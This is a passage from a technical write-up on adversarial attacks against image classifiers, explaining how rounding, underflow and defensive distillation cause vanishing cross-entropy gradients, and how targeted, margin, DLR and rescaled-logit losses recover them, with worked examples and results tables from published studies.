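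If the runner-up is well ahead of the other wrong classes, an untargeted sign step and a sign step towards the runner-up should be nearly the same. A large improvement from targeting the runner-up would then suggest that rounding had spoiled the untargeted gradient. An improvement from targeting another class could have a different cause, because that attack searches in a different direction.

Sometimes the runner-up is not well ahead of the other classes. Suppose dog and ship have equal probabilities, and raising a red value moves one of them closer to cat at the same rate as it moves the other away. The two terms in the untargeted sum cancel, so the derivative for that value is zero at any level of confidence. Choosing either class as the target makes the derivative nonzero. This benefit of targeting is unrelated to saturation and would remain on a computer with unlimited precision.

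A target can also make the gradient direction worse for an attacker who would accept any error. The gradient for "ship" includes the term 0.118 · ∇(z_ship − z_dog), which helps "ship" win by lowering the dog logit, even though this attacker would also accept "dog". The untargeted gradient gives every wrong class's logit a positive weight. The difference matters less on a saturated image, where dog's weight in the targeted gradient is close to zero.

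### When the targeted gradient vanishes

The targeted gradient has a total weight of 1 − p_t, which vanishes only as the target's probability approaches 1, when the attack has already succeeded. As long as some other class has a larger logit than the target, p_t is below one half, so the total weight is above one half. In an untargeted attack, the total weight is smallest before the attack succeeds, when the classifier is confidently right, and it exceeds one half only once p_y has fallen below one half.

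*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* examines both attacks before and after they succeed and finds this reversal in the coefficient on the gap between the two largest logits. However, its formula for a targeted attack that has not yet succeeded mistakenly subtracts the target's probability twice. This gives a coefficient of p_1 − p_t, where p_1 is the probability of the leading class, instead of the p_1 derived above. The difference is negligible at saturation, but with two classes tied at 50%, the published formula gives a weight of zero instead of one half.

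An attacker with white-box access can usually stop as soon as the model predicts the target class, so it does no harm that the gradient fades as p_t approaches 1. The fading matters more in transfer attacks, where the attacker creates an adversarial image on one model, the source, hoping it will also fool another. An image that only just fools the source often fails on the other model, so the attacker keeps going after p_t is close to 1.

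Li, Deng and colleagues noted in *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* that the cross-entropy gradient shrinks steadily during this phase. In an attack with momentum, old gradients can then dominate the running total, and successive changes to the image become nearly parallel. They found that successive changes were very similar even when the attack rescaled each gradient to the same length. They replaced cross-entropy with a loss whose gradient grows as the output approaches the target, and added a term that pushes the image away from its true class.

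In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) tried a simpler loss, −z_t, which raises the target's logit directly. Its derivative with respect to z_t is always −1, whereas that of cross-entropy is p_t − 1, which approaches zero as the target's probability p_t approaches 1. They compared the three losses on 1,000 ImageNet-like photographs with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table shows how often one network assigned the target class to an image made on another.

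| Source → other network | Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| | Li and colleagues' loss | 26.7% | 53.0% | 54.7% |
| | Target logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy | 13.1% | 17.3% | 19.4% |
| | Li and colleagues' loss | 10.1% | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| | Target logit | 17.2% | 39.7% | 43.7% |

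The logit loss has a small advantage after 20 steps and a large one after 300. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the cross-entropy gradient shrinking late in the attack, which would fit the pattern. But their attacks rescale each gradient before adding it to the momentum and then take only the sign of the total, so in exact arithmetic the gradient's shrinking length would have no effect.

The gradients of these losses also differ in direction. Cross-entropy raises the target's logit and lowers the others, while the logit loss only raises the target's. Zhao and colleagues also tested Carlini and Wagner's loss, which uses the gap between the target's logit and the largest other logit. It can keep a constant gradient after success, yet it did consistently worse than the logit loss and, early in the attack, worse than cross-entropy. They suggest that lowering the other logits may interfere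 with raising the target's. If so, the same could be true of cross-entropy, and the gradient's direction may matter more than its length. Li and colleagues' loss, designed to make the gradient grow, did better than cross-entropy in one row of the table and worse in the other, so a longer gradient is evidently not enough.

Which loss worked better also depended on the target. When Zhao and colleagues targeted the runner-up class, cross-entropy succeeded 89.9% of the time and the logit loss 83.8%. When they targeted the lowest-ranked of the 1,000 classes, cross-entropy succeeded 25.1% of the time and the logit loss 52.8%.

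### Raising the probability instead of its logarithm

A targeted attack keeps its gradient on a saturated image only if it climbs the logarithm of p_t. Climbing p_t itself sounds like the same thing, and both have their maximum in the same place, but the chain rule gives

∇p_t = p_t · ∇log p_t = p_t · (sum over j ≠ t of p_j · ∇(z_t − z_j))

The extra factor of p_t makes the total weight p_t · (1 − p_t), which is at most one quarter and approaches zero as p_t approaches 0 or 1. If the target starts with a probability of 10^−8, the total weight is almost 1 for the gradient of log p_t but about 10^−8 for the gradient of p_t. An attacker who optimises the probability itself therefore loses the advantage of having a target when it is most needed, at the start of the attack.

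With two classes, choosing a target has no advantage. Since p_t = 1 − p_y, raising the target's probability is the same as lowering the true class's, and the two gradients have the same length and direction.

The extra factor changes only the length of the gradient, so in exact arithmetic it again doesn't affect a sign step. But code that takes the gradient of the softmax output is as exposed to rounding error as an untargeted attack. Lecture slides from the University of Oslo (2021) advise students to increase the target's logit rather than its softmax output, and leave the reason for them to work out. One good reason is that the gradient of the softmax output contains the factor p_t · (1 − p_t).

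The logit also has a drawback, because a change that raises all the logits by the same amount increases z_t without bringing the target any closer to being the predicted class. Such a change doesn't affect cross-entropy, which depends only on the differences between logits.

### The weights on the logit gradients

All four attacks follow a weighted sum of the same logit gradients. Collecting the terms for each class shows how the weights differ:

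| What the attack does | Weight on ∇z_y | Weight on ∇z_t | Weight on ∇z_j, any other class | Weights as p_y → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises −log p_y (untargeted) | −(1 − p_y) | p_t | p_j | 0, 0, 0 |
| Raises log p_t (targeted) | −p_y | 1 − p_t | −p_j | −1, 1, 0 |
| Raises p_t | −p_t · p_y | p_t · (1 − p_t) | −p_t · p_j | 0, 0, 0 |
| Raises z_t | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 |

For a given network and image, the logit gradients ∇z_y, ∇z_t and ∇z_j are the same in every row, and choosing a target changes only their coefficients. This can help when the untargeted coefficients are too small for the computer or the step rule to use, or when they combine the gradients into a poor direction. It does not repair logit gradients that a defence has made zero or misleading.

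## Rounding, underflow and the case of defensive distillation

In exact arithmetic, a sign step works as well with a gradient of 10^−8 as with a gradient of 1. But neural networks usually run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits and has no positive values below about 10^−45. When a classifier is very confident, rounding error can make the untargeted cross-entropy gradient point in the wrong direction. At still higher confidence, the gradient's components fall below the smallest positive number that the format can represent, and the gradient becomes exactly zero.

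### Two thresholds

A floating-point number works like scientific notation, with a fixed number of digits and an exponent. The 32-bit format keeps 24 significant binary digits. It can hold 0.0000000152 accurately because the exponent accounts for the leading zeros, but 1.0000000152 needs too many digits. The nearest available values are 1 and about 1.00000012, so the computer stores 1.

Softmax produces such sums. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (2019) warns that its exponentials easily become too large or too small to store, especially at low precision. To keep them from becoming too large, software usually first subtracts the largest logit from every logit, which doesn't change the probabilities. If the classifier is right, the true class then adds exp(0) = 1 to the sum, and each wrong class adds exp(−gap), where the gap is the true class's logit minus the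 wrong class's logit. When the wrong classes add less than about 6 × 10^−8 in total, the computed sum is 1 and so is p_y. If one wrong class contributes nearly all of that total, this happens when its gap reaches 24 · ln 2, or about 16.6.

As van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026), in *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, point out, this kind of rounding wipes out only one of the derivatives. The true class's derivative, p_y − 1, is now zero, while those of the wrong classes, p_j, are tiny but still accurate. The attack should follow the sum of p_j · ∇(z_j − z_y), but the computer returns

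sum over j ≠ y of p_j · ∇z_j

An attack that follows this sum raises the wrong classes' logits and ignores the true class's logit. If the same change to the image also raises the true class's logit, the step may achieve nothing. How much this harms the attack depends on the image, since the signs can still be correct if the missing term would not have reversed any of them.

Accuracy also declines before the threshold. At a gap of 16.5, the computed value of 1 − p_y is about 75% too large because the sum rounds to one of two widely spaced values.

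Underflow occurs at much larger gaps, when exp(−gap) is too small to store and becomes zero. The wrong classes' derivatives then become zero too, so the whole gradient is zero and PGD does not move. The table gives both thresholds for three number formats. The underflow figures come from *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, and the rounding figures follow from the number of binary digits.

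| Format | Binary digits | Gap at which p_y rounds to 1 | Gap at which exp(−gap) underflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 11 | 7.6 | 16.6 |
| 32-bit | 24 | 16.6 | 103.3 |
| 64-bit | 53 | 36.7 | 744.4 |

In practice, 32-bit underflow can start at a smaller gap. Beyond a gap of about 87, the format stores numbers with fewer digits of precision, and some hardware and software settings replace them with zero. The marked bubble with a zero gradient in *Busting the Paper Ballot* has a gap of 97.8, so the system probably replaced such small numbers with zero.

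On one of the ballot networks, a ResNet-20, the gradient was zero at the first step for all 500 marked and 500 unmarked bubbles tested. An improved version of PGD with the same loss failed on every image, even with a budget of 255/255. That budget lets the attacker replace any image with any other, so no working classifier can be robust to it.

### A worked example with three classes

Suppose a classifier takes just two numbers as input and has three classes: the true class y and the wrong classes a and b. At some input, the logits and their gradients are

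| Class | Logit | Gradient of the logit |
|---|---|---|
| y | 20 | (2, 0) |
| a | 2 | (1, 1) |
| b | 0 | (0, 0) |

The gaps are 18 and 20, so the wrong classes have probabilities of about 1.5 × 10^−8 and 2.1 × 10^−9. In exact arithmetic, the untargeted gradient is

1.5 × 10^−8 · (−1, 1) + 2.1 × 10^−9 · (−2, 0) ≈ (−1.9 × 10^−8, 1.5 × 10^−8)

Its signs are (−, +), so a sign step of size α lowers the first number and raises the second. This lowers z_y by 2α and leaves z_a unchanged, so the true class's lead over a shrinks by 2α.

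In 32-bit arithmetic, the two small probabilities add up to less than 6 × 10^−8, so p_y rounds to 1 and the term for the true class disappears. The computed gradient is

1.5 × 10^−8 · (1, 1) + 2.1 × 10^−9 · (0, 0) = (1.5 × 10^−8, 1.5 × 10^−8)

with signs (+, +). A step in this direction raises z_y and z_a by 2α each. The true class still leads a by 18, and its lead over b has grown. As long as the logits' gradients stay the same, a thousand such steps are no better than one.

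An attack that raises log p_a, the logarithm of the target's probability, gives the true class a weight of −p_y and the target a weight of 1 − p_a. Both are within 2 × 10^−8 of −1 and 1, so rounding hardly matters:

−1 · (2, 0) + 1 · (1, 1) = (−1, 1)

The signs are (−, +), as in the exact untargeted gradient. Since a is the runner-up, the two attacks would take the same step in exact arithmetic, so the target helps here only by avoiding the rounding error.

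Multiplying all the logits by 10 makes them 200, 20 and 0, and makes their gradients ten times as long. The correct class's logit is now at least 180 above the others, so both wrong-class probabilities underflow to zero. The untargeted gradient is therefore exactly (0, 0), but the gradient towards a is (−10, 10).

| Logits | Exact untargeted signs | 32-bit untargeted signs | 32-bit signs with target a |
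|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 2, 0 | (−, +) | (+, +) | (−, +) |
| 200, 20, 0 | (−, +) | (0, 0) | (−, +) |

The last column requires code that computes log p_a directly from the logits, as z_a − log(sum of exp(z_j)). With the larger logits this is 20 − 200 = −180, an ordinary number. A program that computes p_a first gets zero and then takes the logarithm of zero, so it has no usable gradient. Two implementations of the same targeted loss can therefore behave very differently on a saturated model.

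A random start can also make the untargeted attack work if it happens to land where the gap is below 16.6. The true class's derivative is then nonzero and the attack may proceed normally, although *Busting the Paper Ballot* cautions that zero gradients can reappear after the first step.

In 64-bit arithmetic, the untargeted gradient would have the right signs for the smaller logits. For the larger ones, its signs would be (+, +), because their gap of 180 exceeds the 64-bit rounding threshold but is well short of underflow. Van den Beemt and colleagues therefore call higher precision a "band-aid solution". Ordinary cross-entropy training keeps enlarging the logits after the network has fitted its data, so they can eventually outgrow any fixed precision.

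Their experiments show that higher precision helps but is not always enough. Earlier researchers had reported that networks become robust to PGD if trained for long enough. When Van den Beemt and colleagues trained a small network on 1,000 MNIST digits for a million updates, it gained this robustness in 32-bit arithmetic but not in 64-bit. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 without normalisation layers gained it at both precisions, though later in 64-bit. An attack that shrank the logits before computing the loss left the ResNet18 with practically no accuracy. However, the logits have to shrink enough. The attack limits the largest difference between two logits to 20, so it would leave the example with logits 20, 2 and 0 unchanged.

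### How defensive distillation enlarges the logits

Nobody had tried to protect the ballot networks or these overtrained ones. Defensive distillation produced the same effect in networks that were supposed to be robust. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted it from a method for compressing a large network into a smaller one. It adds to softmax a constant T, the temperature, which divides every logit:

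p_i = exp(z_i / T) / (sum of exp(z_j / T) over all classes j)

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, and T = 1 gives ordinary softmax. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a network on the normal labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run the training images through it at the same temperature and record the probabilities it gives to every class.
3. Train a second network of the same design at the same temperature, with these probabilities as its labels.
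4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

Papernot and colleagues reasoned that the recorded probabilities contain more information than a single label. A badly written 7 might receive 60% for "7" and 40% for "1", from which the second network can learn that the two digits look alike. They expected training on these probabilities to prevent overfitting and make the network's output change more smoothly around the training images. They also showed that, for fixed logits, raising T shrinks the derivatives of the probabilities. They suspected that the trained weights would preserve this low sensitivity after T returned to 1, but said this needed further analysis.

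But training changes the logits. The loss at temperature T depends only on z/T, so a network can reach the same loss as an ordinary one by making its logits T times larger. Carlini and Wagner checked this by adding up the absolute values of each image's logits. The average total was 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100.

Setting T back to 1 removes the division but leaves the logits large. Suppose that at T = 100 the second network gives the true class a probability of 90% and one wrong class 10%. The logits then differ by 100 · ln 9, or about 220. At T = 1, the ratio of the two probabilities rises from 9 to 9^100, or about 10^95, and the smaller probability underflows in 32-bit arithmetic. The network becomes extremely confident but still assigns every image to the same class as before.

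The defence's original measurements fit this account. Papernot and colleagues computed gradients for 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 32-bit arithmetic. The average size of a gradient's components was below 10^−40 for eight of these images on the ordinary network and for 7,908 on the network distilled at T = 100. They took the small gradients as evidence that the network had become smoother. However, 10^−40 is in the range where 32-bit numbers lose digits, as one would expect from saturation. Confidence had also risen. At T = 20, accuracy was 81.39% and average confidence, with errors counted as zero, was 81.06%, so the network was about 99.6% confident on average when it was right.

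### The attack it first defeated was targeted

Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with their own attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few pixels by a large amount. At each step, it uses derivatives to find the pair of pixels that most favours the target class and sets both to an extreme value. It stops when the network predicts the target or 112 input values have changed, which is about 14% of an MNIST image.

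They took 100 images from each dataset and attacked each one with all nine wrong classes as targets, which gave 900 attempts per network. The table shows the share that reached the target.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| T = 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| T = 50 | 1.45% | 6.23% |
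| T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

At T = 1, the second network still learns from the first one's probabilities, but the temperature no longer enlarges its logits. The attack then worked about as well as without distillation, succeeding slightly less often on MNIST and slightly more often on CIFAR-10. This suggests that nearly all of the apparent protection came from the temperature rather than the more informative labels.

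The 0.45% figure corresponds to four of the 900 attempts, so an attacker who would accept any error and tried every wrong class would have succeeded on at most four of the 100 MNIST images. If choosing a target were enough to overcome saturation, this evaluation should have exposed the problem.

Choosing a target probably didn't defeat the masking because the attack used the gradients of the softmax probabilities. JSMA originally used the gradients of the logits, but Papernot and colleagues told Carlini and Wagner privately that they had switched to the softmax gradients for distilled networks. The gradient of the target's probability p_t contains the factor p_t, which is absent from the gradient of log p_t. On a saturated network, p_t can underflow to zero, making its gradient zero for every target. Carlini and Wagner likewise attribute the failure to the size of the logits, which makes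 the softmax output almost all-or-nothing.

Szegedy and colleagues' original attack, which uses a general optimisation method called L-BFGS, was also targeted and also failed. It minimises

c · (squared L2 distance from the original image) + (cross-entropy of the target class)

for a constant c. At the original image, the distance term has a gradient of zero, so the loss has to supply the initial push. Carlini and Wagner report that the loss gradient rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so the optimiser made no progress and stopped.

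This is puzzling because the gradient of a targeted cross-entropy should be close to full strength on a saturated image. Most plausibly, the program computed the softmax probabilities and then took their logarithm, as in the case above where p_a becomes zero. Software that imposes a minimum probability to avoid taking the logarithm of zero would then return a zero gradient. This is an inference, as Carlini and Wagner do not describe the failure in that much detail. In another passage they equate the gradient of their cross-entropy objective with that of the target's probability. That would fit this explanation, although they may have meant a different objective that uses the probability directly.

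They give the same explanation for DeepFool, an untargeted attack that repeatedly approximates the network with a linear function and steps towards the nearest boundary between classes. When the probabilities do not change at all near the image, the approximation contains no boundary to step towards.

The original form of JSMA differentiates the logits, so it does not suffer from vanishing softmax gradients, but Carlini and Wagner found that it failed too. It considers only pairs of pixels that raise the target's logit and lower the sum of the other logits. It therefore rejects a change that raises the target's logit by 10 and another class's logit by 15, even if that other class would still have no chance of winning. Carlini and Wagner argue that the larger logits of a distilled network make this flaw worse.

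Logit size alone cannot be the reason, however. Multiplying every logit by 100 changes neither the signs that JSMA checks nor its ranking of pixel pairs, so the attack would make the same choices. The distilled network must also differ from an ordinary one in how its logits respond to pixels relative to one another. That is possible, since it is trained separately, with different labels, but Carlini and Wagner's explanation does not establish it.

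### Two ways to repair the attack

The first repair, in Carlini and Wagner's (2016) *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, was to divide the distilled network's logits by T before applying softmax, which brought them back to a normal size. A white-box attacker can do this, and because it doesn't change the order of the classes, any image that fools the rescaled network also fools the real one.

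They also made two smaller changes to JSMA, replacing the product in its scoring rule with a difference and searching for one pixel at a time instead of a pair. On an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, the modified attack reached its target on 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. Without distillation, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and needed more pixels. Carlini and Wagner warn that this comparison is not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it gives no sign that distillation made the network harder to attack.

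Dividing the logits by T should repair an untargeted attack just as well. In the example with logits 200, 20 and 0, dividing by 100 gives 2, 0.2 and 0. The probabilities are then about 77%, 13% and 10%, and the untargeted gradient is about (−0.034, 0.013), which has the right signs. An experiment in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* supports this. PGD was ineffective on a model where almost every component of the cross-entropy gradient was zero, but rescaling the logits was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

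Carlini and Wagner's second repair was to leave softmax out of the loss. Their attacks minimise the difference between the largest non-target logit and the target's logit, together with the size of the change to the image. Against networks distilled at T = 100, these attacks reached their targets 100% of the time on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, under each of the three norms they tested. L-BFGS also worked again once they gave it either this loss or the divided logits.

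Fooling the distilled networks required somewhat larger changes. For a random target, the average L2 change rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. The CIFAR-10 figure nearly doubled, so distillation may have produced a small real gain on that dataset. But a change of 0.60 is still tiny, since spreading it evenly over the image moves each colour value by about three of the 255 brightness steps.

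JSMA and L-BFGS used targets both when they failed and when they succeeded. The difference was in how the attacker turned the logits into a loss. A target protects an attack from saturation only if the loss keeps the target's gradient large and the software computes that gradient without first rounding the target's probability to zero.

### A result that saturation does not explain

The unmodified fast gradient sign method also fails against distilled networks, which Carlini and Wagner again attribute to zero gradients. They report that the defence "still remains effective" against this method after the attacker divides the logits by T, and that they cannot explain why.

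Carlini and Wagner cite Papernot and McDaniel's *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) for this result. Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on 10,000 MNIST images with a budget of 0.3. Its success rate was 88.03% on an ordinary network and below 1.5% on one distilled at T = 100. They do not mention dividing the logits, so saturation alone could explain their figures. The puzzle rests on Carlini and Wagner's brief remark, which gives no success rate.

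Even if the remark is right, the failure doesn't mean that the network was robust. On a distilled MNIST network, Carlini and Wagner's own attack under the same norm needed an average change of 0.14 for the easiest target and 0.25 for the hardest. Both are below the budget of 0.3, so a typical image had adversarial examples within the budget that the single step missed.

The single step may fail because the distilled network's logits curve sharply around the original image. Dividing the logits by T restores sensible weights on their gradients, but those gradients describe the logits only close to the image, and a step of 0.3 covers almost a third of the brightness range. An attack that took many small steps on the divided logits would correct its direction along the way. If that attack succeeded, curvature would probably be the cause. The logit gradients themselves would be the more likely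 problem if it also failed, and neither choosing a target nor reducing the logit scale would fix them.

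## Loss functions that keep a gradient without a target

Choosing a target fixes the class that the attack aims for and replaces a loss whose gradient vanishes on saturated images with one whose gradient stays large. Several untargeted losses also keep a large gradient on these images, so an attacker can avoid the vanishing gradient without choosing a target. If these losses succeed where untargeted cross-entropy fails, a target is not essential to the attack's success.

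### The margin loss

The margin loss is the largest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit:

m(x) = z_r − z_y

where r is the runner-up at x. Its gradient is

∇m = ∇(z_r − z_y)

The margin loss's gradient contains no probabilities, so the model's confidence cannot shrink it. The weights are −1 on the true class's logit gradient and 1 on the runner-up's, whether p_y is 0.5 or 1 − 10^−8. The gradient of a targeted cross-entropy attack approaches the same expression as p_y approaches 1, if the target is the runner-up r. The margin loss is therefore in effect a targeted loss that chooses its target again at every step. If "ship" overtakes "dog" as the strongest wrong class, the next step targets "ship".

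In the earlier example with logits of 20, 2 and 0, the margin's gradient is (1, 1) − (2, 0) = (−1, 1). Its signs are correct, unlike those of the 32-bit cross-entropy gradient. With logits ten times as large, the margin's gradient is (−10, 10), whereas the cross-entropy gradient was zero.

The margin also measures success better than cross-entropy does, because it is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Suppose the classifier gives one altered cat photograph 40% for cat and 30% each for dog and ship, and gives another 45% for cat and 55% for dog. The first has the higher cross-entropy, 0.92 against 0.80, but only the second is misclassified.

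A drawback is that the margin ignores every logit except two. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, 2020) illustrates a related problem with a diagram in which the initial gradient leads towards one class, but only a different class can be reached within the perturbation budget. An attack that moves towards the runner-up class can fail in the same way.

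### Seven losses with the same target

Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses before choosing one for their attacks. All seven were targeted, so the comparison shows how much the loss matters in targeted attacks. Each attack minimised the size of the change to the image plus a constant c times the loss, and they chose c for each image by binary search.

The table shows the average L2 change and, in brackets, the success rate on 1,000 MNIST attacks. The best case targets the easiest wrong class to reach, the average case targets a random wrong class, and the worst case targets the hardest. The smoothed versions replace a cut-off at zero with a smooth curve.

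| Loss | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy of the target | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| Margin between probabilities | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| The same, smoothed | 4.54 (77%) | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| Shortfall of the target's probability from one half | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| Logarithm of the target's probability | 1.97 (100%) | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
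| Margin between logits | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| The same, smoothed | 1.96 (100%) | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

The three losses built directly on probabilities often failed, even though each had a target. In the worst case, their average changes to the image look small only because the averages leave out failed attacks and the few successes were on easy images. The two losses based on margins between logits always succeeded, and their changes were about the smallest among the losses that always succeeded.

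Cross-entropy and the logarithm of the target's probability should be almost the same loss, so the difference between their rows is odd. The published formulas don't explain it. The cross-entropy formula has the wrong sign for a loss that the attack minimises, and the logarithm formula takes the logarithm of a negative number. If the latter was meant to be −log(2p_t), it differs from cross-entropy only by a constant and so has the same gradient.

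Carlini and Wagner attribute the failures to the lack of a single constant c that works throughout the attack. They found that on a straight line from an image to an adversarial version of it, the target's logit rises almost linearly, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. The attack therefore needs a huge c to move away from the original image, and the average c for the loss in the fourth row was a million. Once the image moves, the gradient grows from about 2^−20 to about 2^−1, and the same c makes the attack move quickly towards the target while giving little weight to the size of the change. The gradient of a logit margin doesn't depend on the slope of the probability curve, so one value of c can work throughout.

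This problem comes from the gradient's length, so a PGD attack that uses only the gradient's signs would avoid it in exact arithmetic. The table therefore doesn't show how the seven losses would rank under PGD.

### Why a margin between probabilities still saturates

With two classes, the probability margin p_r − p_y equals 1 − 2p_y, and the chain rule gives

∇(p_r − p_y) = 2 · p_y · p_r · ∇(z_r − z_y)

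The direction is the same as for the logit margin, but the factor p_r vanishes as the classifier becomes confident. With more classes, the gradient is

∇(p_r − p_y) = p_r · (sum over j of p_j · ∇(z_r − z_j)) + p_y · (sum over j of p_j · ∇(z_j − z_y))

The first sum is multiplied by p_r. In the second, the term for the true class is zero and every other term contains a wrong class's probability. The whole gradient therefore vanishes at saturation, much as the cross-entropy gradient does. Rounding also harms both gradients in the same way. For logits of 20, 2 and 0, ordinary 32-bit code loses the true class's term and returns the signs (+, +) instead of (−, +).

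This matters for the Guided Adversarial Margin Attack (GAMA), which Sriramanan and colleagues introduced as a stronger alternative to standard PGD. For an original image x and an altered image x', it maximises

p_r(x') − p_y(x') + λ · ‖p(x') − p(x)‖²

where p(x) is the list of softmax probabilities for x. The extra term rewards any departure from the original probabilities. It gives more weight to classes whose probabilities have already changed a lot, which helps the attack settle on a direction early, and λ falls to zero during the run so that only the margin remains at the end.

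The extra term can't rescue the attack on a saturated image. Its gradient is

2λ · (sum over j of [p_j(x') − p_j(x)] · ∇p_j(x'))

Near a saturated image, the probabilities have barely changed and their gradients are tiny, so each term is the product of two very small numbers. The original definition uses softmax outputs, although *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) describes this term as a distance between logits, which would keep a usable gradient under saturation.

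### Dividing out the scale of the logits

Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 leaves every classification unchanged but makes the margin's gradient 1,000 times as long. A sign step ignores this. Still, Croce and Hein, who introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, point out that extreme rescaling could in principle mask the margin's gradient too. Their alternative is the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR:

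DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − z_r) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

where z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. Replace every logit z_i by a · z_i + b, with a positive. The b cancels in each difference, and the a multiplies both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels as well. For the cat photograph with logits of 4, 2 and −1, the loss is −2/5, or −0.4. Doubling the logits gives −4/10, which is the same.

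The loss lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and is positive for a misclassified one. The denominator uses the third-largest logit because the second-largest would make the ratio exactly −1 on every correctly classified image, so its gradient would be zero. The targeted version replaces z_r with z_t. It also replaces z_(3) with the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits, because otherwise the loss would be constant whenever the target ranked third.

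The denominator also changes the gradient's direction. While the image is correctly classified, and s is the class ranked third,

∇DLR = ∇(z_r − z_y) / (z_y − z_s) + [(z_y − z_r) / (z_y − z_s)²] · ∇(z_y − z_s)

The second term raises the loss by increasing the true class's lead over the third class, which doesn't help fool the classifier. In the example with logits of 20, 2 and 0, the two terms are (−0.05, 0.05) and (0.09, 0). Their sum is (0.04, 0.05), so the sign step is (+, +), the same useless step that rounding caused with cross-entropy. It raises z_y and z_a equally, so the gap between them stays at 18. If the logit gradients stay the same, the attack keeps raising the first number until the lead over the third class has grown from 20 to 36. Scale invariance can therefore make an attack less accurate, even with perfect arithmetic.

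Yu and Xu proposed a different repair in 2023, which keeps cross-entropy but divides the logits first. In the version that Yu, Xu and colleagues describe in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, the loss is

CE(T · z / Δ, y), with Δ = z_(1) − z_(2) and T = 1

so the two largest logits always differ by 1 after rescaling. On a correctly classified image, p_y is then at most 73%, and the wrong classes keep a total weight of at least 0.27. Logits of 20, 2 and 0 become about 1.11, 0.11 and 0, and the gradient is about (−0.034, 0.012), with the right signs. The same happens with logits of 200, 20 and 0.

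The attack has to treat Δ as a constant when it computes the gradient. With two classes, the rescaled gap is always 1, so the loss doesn't change until the classifier errs, and differentiating through the division would give a gradient of zero.

### How much to rescale

Yu and colleagues then asked which value of T is best. They multiplied the logits by a factor c and studied the weight on the direction from the true class to the runner-up. Before an untargeted attack succeeds, this weight is c · (1 − p_y), with p_y computed from the scaled logits. Increasing c raises the weight at first, but when c is large, 1 − p_y shrinks exponentially and the weight falls towards zero.

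Before a targeted attack succeeds, the weight keeps rising with the scale. The corresponding coefficient in the paper subtracts an extra p_t, as mentioned earlier, but correcting this doesn't change the conclusion, because c and the leading class's probability both increase.

The pattern is easy to compute with two classes. Suppose their logits differ by 1, so that scaling by c makes the gap c. The untargeted weight is then c / (1 + exp(c)), and the targeted weight is c / (1 + exp(−c)).

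| Gap after scaling | Untargeted weight | Targeted weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.048 | 0.052 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 1.28 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.033 | 4.97 |
| 20 | 4 × 10^−8 | 20 |

The untargeted weight peaks at a gap of about 1.28. Yu and Xu's original choice of 1 already gives 97% of the maximum, so a better scale can add little with two classes. Yu and colleagues' new loss recomputes the best scale before every step. On the CIFAR-10 models they tested under the L-infinity norm, it lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.19 points more than the original loss did.

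The exact peak also depends on Yu and colleagues' questionable assumption that rounding adds an error of fixed maximum size to the product c · (1 − p_y). But much of the rounding occurs when the computer calculates p_y. Multiplying by c then enlarges the error and the value by the same factor, so c cancels out of the relative error, and a smaller scale is numerically safer.

Very small logits also cause problems for attacks. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) examined a defence by Jin and Rinard whose logits were so close to zero that its most confident prediction had a probability below 0.51. An untargeted cross-entropy attack left it with 52.34% accuracy. Rescaling the logits lowered this to 18.29%, and a further version of the loss, which adds random noise to the outputs so that the attack explores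 more classes, lowered it to 7.54%.

Nearly equal probabilities may be part of the reason, because they make cross-entropy push the input towards all the wrong classes at once. They can't be the whole reason, since the margin loss uses only the runner-up and still left 47.78%. Whatever the cause, the attacker overcame it without choosing a target.

### A large gap on Neural Level Sets

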